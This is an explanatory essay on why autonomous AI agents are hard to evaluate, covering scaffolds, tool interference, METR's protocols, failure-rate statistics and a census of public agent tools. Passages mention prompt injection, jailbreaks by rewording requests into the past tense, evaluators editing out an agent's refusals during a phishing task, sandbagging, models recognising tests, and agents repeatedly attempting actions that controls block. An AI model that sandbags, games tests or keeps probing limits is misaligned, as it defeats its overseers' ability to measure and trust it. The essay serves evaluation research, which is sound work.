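# Why the spread of autonomous AI agents makes their safety and capability harder to evaluate

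## What an AI agent is and how it is tested

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools and runs in a loop, so that it takes actions towards a goal over several steps. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces more text. With tools, a line of that text can run a program, open a web page, send an email or move money. Developers have built agents for jobs including research, software engineering, robotic control and customer service, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI that drew on more than 100 experts.

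Evaluation means finding out what such a system can do and what harm it may cause. Companies and governments partly base decisions about releasing a model on the results, so it matters how well tests before release predict the system's behaviour afterwards. This is hard to judge for a chatbot and harder for an agent, because much of what determines an agent's behaviour lies outside the model.

### The parts of an agent

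A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and the agent works the way real ones do. Its model comes from an AI company. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that supplies the shop's instructions, keeps a record of the run so far and carries out the actions the model requests. The agent has four tools that let it look up an order, read the returns policy, pay a refund and email the customer. Its permissions let it pay up to £100 by itself, and an employee has to approve anything above that. The environment is everything the tools interact with: the order database, the payment system and the customers.

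A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived cracked. The scaffold sends the model the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message. The model produces a line or two of reasoning and then a request to look up the order. The scaffold parses the request, queries the database and adds the result to the prompt. The model next requests the returns policy, which covers breakages within 30 days, and then a £60 refund. The scaffold checks the amount against the limit and sends the request to the payment system. Finally, the model writes an email confirming the refund, and the run ends.

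*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, describes the same cycle in some early agents of this type. At each step, the model received the original prompt and the history of thoughts, actions and results. An early mistake can therefore affect every later step.

Change one part of the refund agent and the shop has a different system. The model is the obvious case. Kinniment and colleagues ran one scaffold with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, a pre-release version and the one that OpenAI launched after further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The launched version completed three more of their 12 tasks, although OpenAI had not trained it for them. (They made one run per task, so the exact margin deserves some caution.)

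Small edits to the scaffold matter too. The same team noticed that GPT-4 kept computing values in Python without printing them, so it never received the results. They added an instruction to print any values it needed. According to *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, even time limits, unstable infrastructure and limited computing resources shift agents' benchmark scores. In the shop, an agent told to "close every request quickly" might give very different refunds from one told to check every claim.

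Adding a tool can create new ways for an agent to fail. If the shop adds a web browser so that the agent can check courier websites, any page it opens may contain hidden instructions that divert it from its task, an attack known as prompt injection. Changing the agent's permissions can raise the stakes even if the model's output stays the same. If the shop raises the payment limit from £100 to £5,000, a single wrong payment can cost fifty times as much. The environment can also change while everything else stays the same. *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent on a corporate laptop, which has access to different data than the same agent on a personal phone and operates with different stakes.

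The terminology is not settled. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses "agent harness" for the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model, which is roughly the scaffold. Engineers also use "harness" for the software that runs a test. The two are worth distinguishing because only the scaffold is deployed with the agent.

### From grading an answer to grading a run

An evaluator needs only the question, the reply and an answer key to test a chatbot on a factual question, but needs much more to test an agent.

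| Step | One chatbot answer | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | Write a question with a known answer | Write customer requests, and the orders and policy behind them |
| Build the environment | Usually nothing to build | Copy the database, imitate the payment system, decide how customers reply |
| Run | One prompt, one reply | Many steps, each dependent on earlier results |
| Record | Save the reply | Save the trajectory: every message, tool call and result |
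| Grade | Compare the reply with the key | Check payments and records, then how the agent reached them |
| Aggregate | Count correct answers | Combine repeated runs on tasks of unequal difficulty |

Each added step involves choices that affect the score. Kinniment and colleagues defined a task by four sets of instructions: one for the agent, one for preparing its environment, one for simulating parts of the world during the run, and one for judging the result. Their hardest tasks included obtaining a real student's university password with a phishing email. The student had consented, and the testers intercepted the agent's emails and played the student's part. Evaluators now commonly use a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a test from affecting real systems. With either method, evaluators have to decide how the simulated world responds, and an agent may do well only because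 that world is simpler than the real one.

Evaluators must also decide what to grade. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked the flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, an email promising the kettle's owner £60 does not show that the money has left the shop's account.

Checking only the final state can miss problems in how the agent reached it. The refund agent might pay the right sum after reading a dozen other customers' orders, and a grader that looks only at the payment would pass it. To catch this, someone has to inspect the trajectory, the full record of the run. Trajectories also show whether the agent or its tools caused a failure. In the 2023 phishing run, a flaw in the browsing tool kept the agent from typing into a web page, and a human had to scroll the page for it. In the same run,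 the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target and wrote that person's details into the email. Either problem could have left the task unfinished. Only the second was the agent's error, but a results table would not show which had occurred.

One run is rarely enough to tell how well an agent performs a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that success could vary widely between runs with identical agents and prompts, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. An evaluator who runs each refund request only once may get results that are due to chance.

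### Ability and harm

A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do, while a safety evaluation tests whether it causes or permits harm, however capable it is. Suppose the shop's evaluator writes 200 valid requests and the agent pays the right amount on every one, earning a perfect capability score. Then a stranger quotes another customer's order number and asks where the parcel went. The agent looks up the order and emails back the customer's home address. It fails the safety test by using the same skill, looking up orders, that helped it earn the perfect capability score. An agent that refuses every request would pass any test that counts wrongful payments, but it would be useless to the shop.

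Researchers sometimes deliberately test an agent's ability separately from its inclination, as Kinniment and colleagues did. When an agent refused a step on ethical grounds, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the run continue. The phishing run needed ten such edits, about 6% of the agent's actions. This method makes sense if the worry is that someone will steal a model and train away its refusals. With refusals edited out, a low score reflects lack of skill, but a high score would be little evidence of how the agent behaves when nobody edits its output.

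Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between capabilities and what they call propensities, the ways a model tends to behave. They cite a study of language models trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, stayed close to those of more reliable versions. The study looked at conversation, so it applies to agents only by analogy, but it shows that a model's behaviour can get worse without much change in its capability score.

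The two kinds of test overlap, because incompetence can also be dangerous. In another of the 2023 runs, an agent built on Claude had to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed the program's location incorrectly, wrote a restart script based on that guess, and tested the script by killing the running process. The process was a dummy, but if it had been the real scaffold, the agent would have shut itself down with no working way to restart.

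### The 2023 and 2024 METR documents

Kinniment and colleagues did this work in 2023 as the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. They tested whether agents could make money, buy computing power, install copies of themselves on new machines and change strategy when one failed, abilities they called autonomous replication and adaptation. Four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude, each attempted 12 tasks that ranged from finding a password in a file system to the phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the team judged them far from able to replicate on their own.

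The team's caution about these results is more relevant now than the results themselves. They wrote that the results applied to the four agents and set no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, because somebody else might write a better scaffold, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or build tools that make online services easier for a model to use. They also noted that their versions of GPT-4 did not support plugins, OpenAI's add-on tools at the time, and that versions with plugins might make more capable agents.

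In its example protocol of March 2024, METR tried to account for that problem. Evaluators first improve the agent's performance on practice tasks by adjusting its prompts, scaffold and training, which is known as elicitation. They have done enough when another team could not "rapidly and predictably" raise performance on the real test. They then run the agent on separate test tasks, score the runs and combine the scores. METR also asked evaluators to read the record of any run that scored below full marks, in case the task or the software was at fault.

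The combined score works as follows. METR sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with level 0 covering 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covering 4 to 16 minutes, and so on up to level 6, at 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total *L*. The score in hours is

*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

One of METR's illustrative agents succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% of tasks at the successive levels, so its *L* is 3.34 and its *H* is about 1.7 hours. Another succeeds on 100%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, so its *L* is 3.7 and its *H* is about 2.8 hours. The second agent ranks higher and completes a fifth of the month-long tasks, but it fails 30% of the tasks that take a person 4 to 16 minutes, compared with 6% for the first. A shop choosing between the two to handle refunds would probably want the first,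 despite its lower *H*.

METR acknowledged that human working time is a poor guide to what a model finds difficult, that the score didn't reflect which tasks mattered most for risk, and that nobody had tested experimentally whether it rose smoothly with a model's power. Still, METR cautiously judged that if a model scored below one hour, deploying it or scaling it up fourfold was unlikely to carry a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%.

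The protocol also asked evaluators to adjust the score for later improvements, such as gains from several more months of elicitation. This adjustment helps when an agent may get better at tasks like those in the suite, but it is less useful when users give the agent work that the suite does not represent.

### The claim that uses and risks are hard to foresee

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes this second difficulty. Users can customise an agent through prompts or by integrating new tools, which makes its uses and potential risks particularly hard to foresee. The paper gives this as a reason to track and monitor what agents do. For example, the shop could add a courier-tracking tool, and the company that tested the model would not know. The shop might do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting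 agents to tools.

The claim is plausible, but the catalogue contains only one sentence on it, which cites earlier work and includes no measurement. Part of the difficulty predates agents. Reuel and colleagues calculate that the vocabulary of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, allows about 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), against perhaps 10^80 particles in the observable universe, so nobody could test even a plain chatbot on every input. They add that when a model does not show an ability in a test, the evaluator often cannot tell whether the model lacks it or the test failed to bring it out. Agents are different because their tools, permissions and surroundings vary along with the text, and because they may already have acted on a bad output by the time anyone reads it.

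Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, take a broader approach and reach a compatible view. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Tests often overstate usefulness, as in a study where an agent's code worked but still needed considerable human repair before a real project could use it. Tests can also understate danger, for instance when a model scores below its true ability or recognises that it is being tested.

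They attribute the gap to three limits. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. For example, a multiple-choice format can reward shortcuts. Second, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Besides the study of warm models, they cite medical systems that did well on benchmarks but still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Third, the variety of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure.

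The third limit comes closest to what Reuel and colleagues claim, but the evidence Bengio and colleagues give for it is narrower than that claim. Researchers got past models' safety training by rewording harmful requests, for instance into the past tense. This shows that testers missed variations in wording, but not how often a new tool or job causes an agent to fail in a way that earlier tests missed. Bengio and colleagues also report that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and lack common standards.

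## Why a growing range of uses makes outcomes harder to predict

Several facts support Reuel and colleagues' claim about unforeseeable uses, though some matter less than one would think judging by the raw numbers alone. The number of possible set-ups grows very quickly as developers add tools. An agent's overall failure rate depends on which set-ups people use, and rare failures take many runs to find. An agent that fails a task in a test may still be able to do it.

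### Tool sets multiply, and tools interfere

Suppose the refund agent's scaffold supports 20 optional tools, and each shop turns on the ones it wants. Each tool is either on or off, so there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible tool sets, and a 21st tool would double that number.

Twenty tools can be combined into about a million different sets, but this is a problem for evaluators only if tools change one another's effects. If each tool, such as a courier tracker, had the same effect whatever else the agent could use, an evaluator could measure each one separately and add up the effects. That would take 21 measurements, one for the agent with no tools and one for each tool.

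Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that are reasonable separately can make an agent less effective when it has them together. Its example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share a task. If a developer adds an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the system has three ways to reach the same code: the website, the command line and the new server. Switching to another version of the code in the browser leaves the command line on the old version. The agents may then disagree about which version they are working on, and spend extra rounds debugging or fail the task.

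Microsoft's researchers launched and inspected 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries to see how often they had features that could cause agents to fail. They found name collisions between 775 tools, and 32 servers offered a tool called "search". They also used GPT-4.1 to check 5,983 tool results that carried no error flag, and it classified 3,536 of them as describing errors. An agent that relied on the flag would have treated all of those as successes. Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. A server can also change its list of tools at any time, so the tools may change after a test. The survey did not measure how often any of this makes an agent fail, and login requirements on many popular servers limited the testing.

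Even a tool that an agent has no reason to use can change the agent's behaviour. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when they had access to a related but useless tool, such as one that looks up current weather. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without tools, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that checked only whether the model left the useless tool alone would have given it a score of 92.2%.

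Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, barely changed, and all six date from 2024 and 2025. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%. That fix is easy for someone who has noticed the problem, but a shop that switches on a tool after testing has no particular reason to look for the problem. Conversation history also affected the results. After one earlier, legitimate use of the tool, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but lost 232 that they had kept.

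Tools also affect refusals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that handle both images and text failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often on average when they used tools. The increase appeared in every model and on every dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of a similar shift occurs once the tool is visible to the model, before anyone tells the model to act. A model's refusal rate without tools is therefore a poor estimate of its refusal rate as an agent.

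Each of these experiments compares a model with and without tools, so none shows that tools interact in complicated ways. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) comes closer by testing all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that require several facts, a small Llama model scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. On school mathematics, a combination of three components scored highest, at 43% correct, compared with 24% for all five.

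Yet a formula that simply added one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 combinations on the fact questions, and adding terms for pairs made its predictions worse. This weakens the argument that outcomes become harder to predict just because the number of combinations grows. If 20 tools behaved like Liu's five components, an evaluator could estimate average performance well from a few dozen measurements. But the evaluator would have to repeat them for each task and model, because the effects changed. Self-reflection lowered the small model's score on the fact questions and raised a larger model's by the same amount. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between the best combination and the full set nearly disappeared. A formula for average scores can also miss a rare, harmful combination, such as a tool that reads customer records alongside one that posts to a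 public website.

### The same agent with a different mix of work

Some uses are harder than others, so an agent's overall failure rate depends on its deployment mix, the shares of different tasks, tools and permissions in its actual use. If a use *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the work and the agent fails at it with probability *f*ᵢ, the overall failure rate is

*F* = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ.

Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of the refund requests in the shop's tests. Employees then start giving it warranty disputes and supplier invoices, which nobody tested, and it fails on 10% of those. When the new work is a tenth of the total, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. When the new work reaches half, the rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. The failure rate has almost tripled, though nobody has changed the model, the scaffold or the tools. If the shop reran its original test, it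 would still find a 1% failure rate.

Before release, the evaluator is in a worse position than this, because the 10% is unknown. The evaluator can say only that the agent's failure rate on untested work is between 0% and 100%.

| Share of untested work | Overall failure if the agent fails on 10% of it | Possible range if its failure rate is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 0.7% to 30.7% |
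| 50% | 5.5% | 0.5% to 50.5% |

By the same formula, the overall failure rate would fall if the new work were easier than refunds. These figures are invented, and a change in the mix of uses matters only as much as failure rates differ between them. There is some reason to expect agents to do worse on untested work, since developers adjust prompts and scaffolds until the agent does well on the tasks they have. But this is only a tendency, and its size has to be measured.

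Any single score for an agent reflects a particular mix of tasks, even if nobody chose that mix deliberately. METR's score in hours gives its seven levels of task length equal weight, as if each level supplied a seventh of the work. That would be unrealistic for a company whose tasks nearly all take a person a few minutes. Once people are using the agent, developers can replace such assumptions with measured shares of use.

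### Rare failures need many runs

Some failures are too rare to appear in a short test. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the runs are independent, and the evaluator sees no failures in *n* runs. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

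*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A shop with 1,000 requests a week could still see about ten failures a week at that rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The 1% bound applies to one kind of use. Suppose a developer wants that bound for each combination of ten domains, seven sets of permissions and four environments. That makes 280 combinations and, at 300 runs each, 84,000 runs. If each run costs $10 for computing, the simulated environment and grading (an assumed figure), the total is $840,000. A bound of 0.1% would cost $8.4 million. A large AI company could pay either sum, but the refund agent's owner could not. The runs would also have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

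Even $840,000 of testing would not give 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 1% of the time in all 280 combinations. If it failed 1% of the time in every combination, about 14 of the 280 would still show no failures by luck. Reaching that confidence for all 280 at once would take about 863 runs without a failure in each combination, or some 242,000 in total.

A developer who cares only about the overall failure rate *F* can run far fewer tests. If the developer draws 300 tasks at random from the agent's actual work and all of them succeed, *F* is below about 1%, however many combinations the work contains. Opinion polls likewise don't need larger samples for larger populations. This is probably the best reason to think testing is still feasible despite the million tool sets. However, the developer has no actual work to sample before release, and the bound no longer holds once the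 mix of tasks changes. A low overall rate can also hide severe problems in rare uses, since a use that makes up 0.5% of the work could fail every time while *F* stayed below 1%.

Test runs also have to be independent. An evaluator who repeats one refund request three hundred times learns a lot about that request and little about others. Longer tasks have higher failure rates because errors compound over steps.

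Evaluators often search for failures instead of sampling real use. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), a program generated 1,000 test cases for each of two environments, and the researchers checked what the first 10, 20 and so on up to 100 cases revealed. Running more cases uncovered more kinds of unsafe tool use, but each increase added fewer new ones, and the paper treats complete coverage as unattainable in practice. This kind of search finds problems worth fixing, but it doesn't give a failure rate because its cases aren't drawn in proportion to real use.

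### What a failed attempt shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but never an upper one. When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. But a failure may reflect the test instead of the model, as Reuel and colleagues also point out, and evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have got the best out of a model.

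Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes beyond its allotted memory. Project Naptime then introduced a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone who had taken the first result as the model's limit would have underestimated its single-attempt success rate by a factor of about 14.

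The model in this example is obsolete, but the problem gets worse as the range of uses grows. Every user who writes a new scaffold or connects a new tool is in effect making another attempt to draw out what the model can do. An evaluator has one team and a few weeks, so some of those users will find capabilities that the team missed. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with partial skill at each component of a dangerous task might learn the rest from examples in its prompt.

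Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a capability is absent. That conclusion seems too strong for ordinary users. If a skilled team tries for months to get an agent to break into a server and can't, a shop employee with the same tools is unlikely to manage it next week. METR's rule is to stop improving an agent before a test when another team could not quickly raise its performance, which relies on a similar inference. The inference weakens as new tools appear. It also fails if the model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), which Barnett and Thiergart treat as a serious risk with misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

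The lower bound holds only under the conditions of the test. Flash-Lite could answer Paturi and colleagues' questions, but it stopped answering most of them when a tool was available. This makes little difference to someone worried about dangerous abilities, since the ability could still be drawn out. But the shop needs the agent to perform reliably in its own set-up, and success elsewhere does not guarantee that.

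### Whether a few scores can predict the rest

One objection is that skill generalises. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, and if the same is true of models, a few good benchmarks might predict performance on untested tasks.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index by comparing models tested on several of them and giving more credit for success on harder ones. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks,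 though the lowest is 0.46. In a separate analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in scores to a single factor.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a benchmark whose results span many years will correlate with nearly everything. That correlation is little help in judging whether scores can separate two current models that a shop is considering. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained just four models, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

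How well a high general score predicts performance on a new job also depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers work to improve all of them at the same time. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds, but a high general score would carry over to unfamiliar jobs only in the deep one. In the contingent world, it would carry over only to jobs that developers had trained for.

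The analysis found one large factor, which accounted for about half the variation, and a much smaller second one. The second factor gave positive weight to several agent benchmarks and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which explains the title. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The second factor was only borderline significant, but it does depart from the general score on agent tasks.

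Direct comparisons between ordinary benchmarks and agent benchmarks are less encouraging than Epoch AI's overall figures. Rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, had correlations of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44 with three general benchmarks. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and tests of agents in coding and customer service. Comparing models with similar general ability could produce that result even if skill does generalise, so it does not show that general ability harms agents. *PACE* (2026) argues instead that a well-chosen set of questions from cheaper tests should in principle predict agent scores, because those tests already measure the planning, code generation and checking that repairing software requires.

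Tests that are more alike agree better. The spatial planning part of *AgentVQA* ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as an interactive benchmark of physical tasks, with a correlation of 0.895. The shop could reasonably expect an agent's results on refunds to help predict its results on exchanges, but they would probably be less useful for predicting how it handles supplier invoices.

Safety scores generalise much less from one benchmark to another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in stored records, resists hidden instructions, and carries out harmful tasks. The median correlation between scores on different benchmarks was 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of the 18 at avoiding harmful tasks, yet it wrongly labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe.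 *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence of a shared ranking, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues note that the benchmarks measure different behaviours, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but one safety score cannot stand in for the rest. They also warn about small samples. Two of the benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other when the team had tested seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

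A model with better benchmark scores will probably also be better at an untested task, particularly if the task resembles something in the benchmarks. This helps a buyer choose between models, but not estimate how often the chosen model will fail. Suppose one model fails on 1% of refunds and 10% of invoices, and another fails on 2% of refunds and 30% of invoices. The first model is better at both tasks, but a buyer could not predict either model's invoice failure rate from the refund results alone.

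### Testing the most harmful uses first

Evaluators can also decide that most uses don't need a tight bound. If a failure in use *i* does harm *h*ᵢ, the expected harm per task is Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ *h*ᵢ, and a few uses may account for most of it. A wrong answer about a delivery date loses the shop some goodwill, while a wrong supplier payment might cost £5,000. If ten of the 280 combinations account for nearly all the possible harm, the developer can run 3,000 tests on each of those ten and get a 0.1% bound for $300,000, instead of paying $8.4 million to test all 280 as thoroughly.

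This is a good answer to the cost problem, and some evidence suggests that results from one test of a kind of harm carry over to other tests of the same kind. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on the harmful-task benchmark with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, by far the strongest they found. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 19 models, and its range runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

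Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess whether people can misuse a current model, provided that the evaluators are better than attackers at finding ways to do it. Evaluators have some advantages because they can work with a version that has had no safety training, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. They lose most of those advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats.

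Targeted tests reduce the work of checking known dangers but do little to reveal unknown ones. They depend on a correct list of harmful uses, and a new tool or job can add to that list without anyone noticing. The agent that emailed a stranger another customer's home address used the order lookup and an email. An evaluator ranking the refund agent's risks by money would test payments first, because the order lookup seems harmless next to the payment tool. Barnett and Thiergart argue that gaps in the list will be hardest to foresee for systems whose abilities differ most from people's.

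### Limiting what the agent may do

Restricting an agent's permissions can guarantee a limit on losses without a forecast, which no amount of testing can do. If the payment system rejects any refund above £100, no single refund can cost the shop more than that, whatever the customer writes and whichever tools the agent has. The shop doesn't need to know *w*ᵢ or *f*ᵢ, because the limit applies to *h*ᵢ directly. An agent that wrongly pays 1,000 refunds of £100 would still lose the shop £100,000, but a daily limit of £2,000 on all refunds together would cap that loss at £2,000 a day.

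The guarantee covers only what the limit covers, so a cap on payments would not prevent the address from being leaked. The shop could take away the email tool, but then the agent couldn't confirm refunds. The more useful an agent is, the more harm it can do through actions it has to be allowed to take. Limits are also harder to apply when an agent can reach the same system in several ways. In Microsoft's GitHub example, permission to use the MCP server does not carry over to the browser. Restrictions presumably don't carry over either, so a developer who blocks an action on the server also has to block it in the browser and on the command line.

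The code that enforces a limit also has to work. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines how well developers test the software around the model, particularly conditions whose outcome depends on the model's output. Existing tests fully covered only 14 of 98 conditions that control the order of the agent's work. Coverage was highest for conditions that enforce policies, but only 15 of those 30 were fully covered. A condition that isn't fully tested may still work, but a shop that relies on the £100 limit instead of predicting the agent's behaviour has good reason to test the condition that enforces it.

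Limits can also hide how an agent behaves. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated financial transactions, in which models received the same prompts and rules with and without tools. Access to tools changed how safely the models behaved in ways that their text alone did not reveal. The paper also warns that outside controls can stop visible violations while the agent keeps attempting them. If the refund agent tries to pay £400 every day and the payment system blocks it every time, the shop's accounts show no violations. The shop might therefore raise the limit to £5,000, and the next attempt would go through. It can avoid this by logging blocked requests and reading the log before it changes the limit.

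## What agents are used for and what benchmarks cover

The refund agent's overall failure rate depended on how its work was split between refunds and invoices, and the split in that example was invented. Nobody has a complete record of what agents do in practice. Researchers have measured parts of it by counting the tools developers publish for agents and by sampling the requests agents make through one company's models. Others have compared benchmark tasks with the jobs people do.

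### A census of public tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted the tools that MCP servers offer agents. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. MCP servers usually come with public descriptions of their tools, so researchers can see what agents are offered without needing any company's data. Stein found 73,338 candidate servers, mostly on GitHub, and kept the 19,388 that had at least one star from a user and clearly defined their tools. These servers offered 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024, when MCP came out, to February 2026.

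The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The refund agent's order lookup is a perception tool, and its payment and email tools are action tools. The model also matched each tool to a kind of work in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve.

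Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts, and 78% of the time on the kind of work. Most servers are for software, so much of the 78% agreement could arise by chance. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on the kind of work was only 0.32.

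Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of the tools but only 5% of the downloads.

The share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so the 65% reflects which servers developers install. The starting share is the least reliable figure in the series, because servers had only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post on the same census, gives the starting share as 24% in a caption, but the paper gives 27% in its abstract, results and conclusion.

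Stein calls a tool general-purpose if it gives an agent access to an open environment such as the web. The share of downloads that went to these tools grew from 41% to 50%, and about 94% of those downloads were of servers that let the agent act. An evaluator can list what a refund tool does and test each function, but a browser tool can reach any website, including ones that didn't exist at the time of the test. The rise in general-purpose tools is less certain than the rise in action tools, because human labellers agreed with the model on whether a tool was general-purpose only 72% of the time.

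The number of servers with payment tools grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to about 177,000, so the census does not show developers turning towards payments in particular. Agents still have many more ways to move money than before, including a growing number that use cryptocurrencies, whose transfers are often hard to reverse. In other high-stakes occupations, tools tend to handle the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

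### Why downloads are not use

A download shows that a person or a script installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called one of its tools. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning can add a download a day, while a company that installs from its own internal copy adds none. The figures also leave out servers that run remotely and the connectors built into chatbots. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than those they rely on in routine work.

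The paper counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, which also distorts the totals. If a server has nine tools that edit files and one that reads them, each installation adds nine uses to the action total and one to the perception total, even if the agent only ever reads. Part of the 65% may therefore reflect how developers bundle their tools.

Stein compared the downloads with a count of uses from Smithery, a registry that also covers remotely hosted servers. IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads. Downloads seem to overstate the share of IT tools, though these tools are a large majority by both measures.

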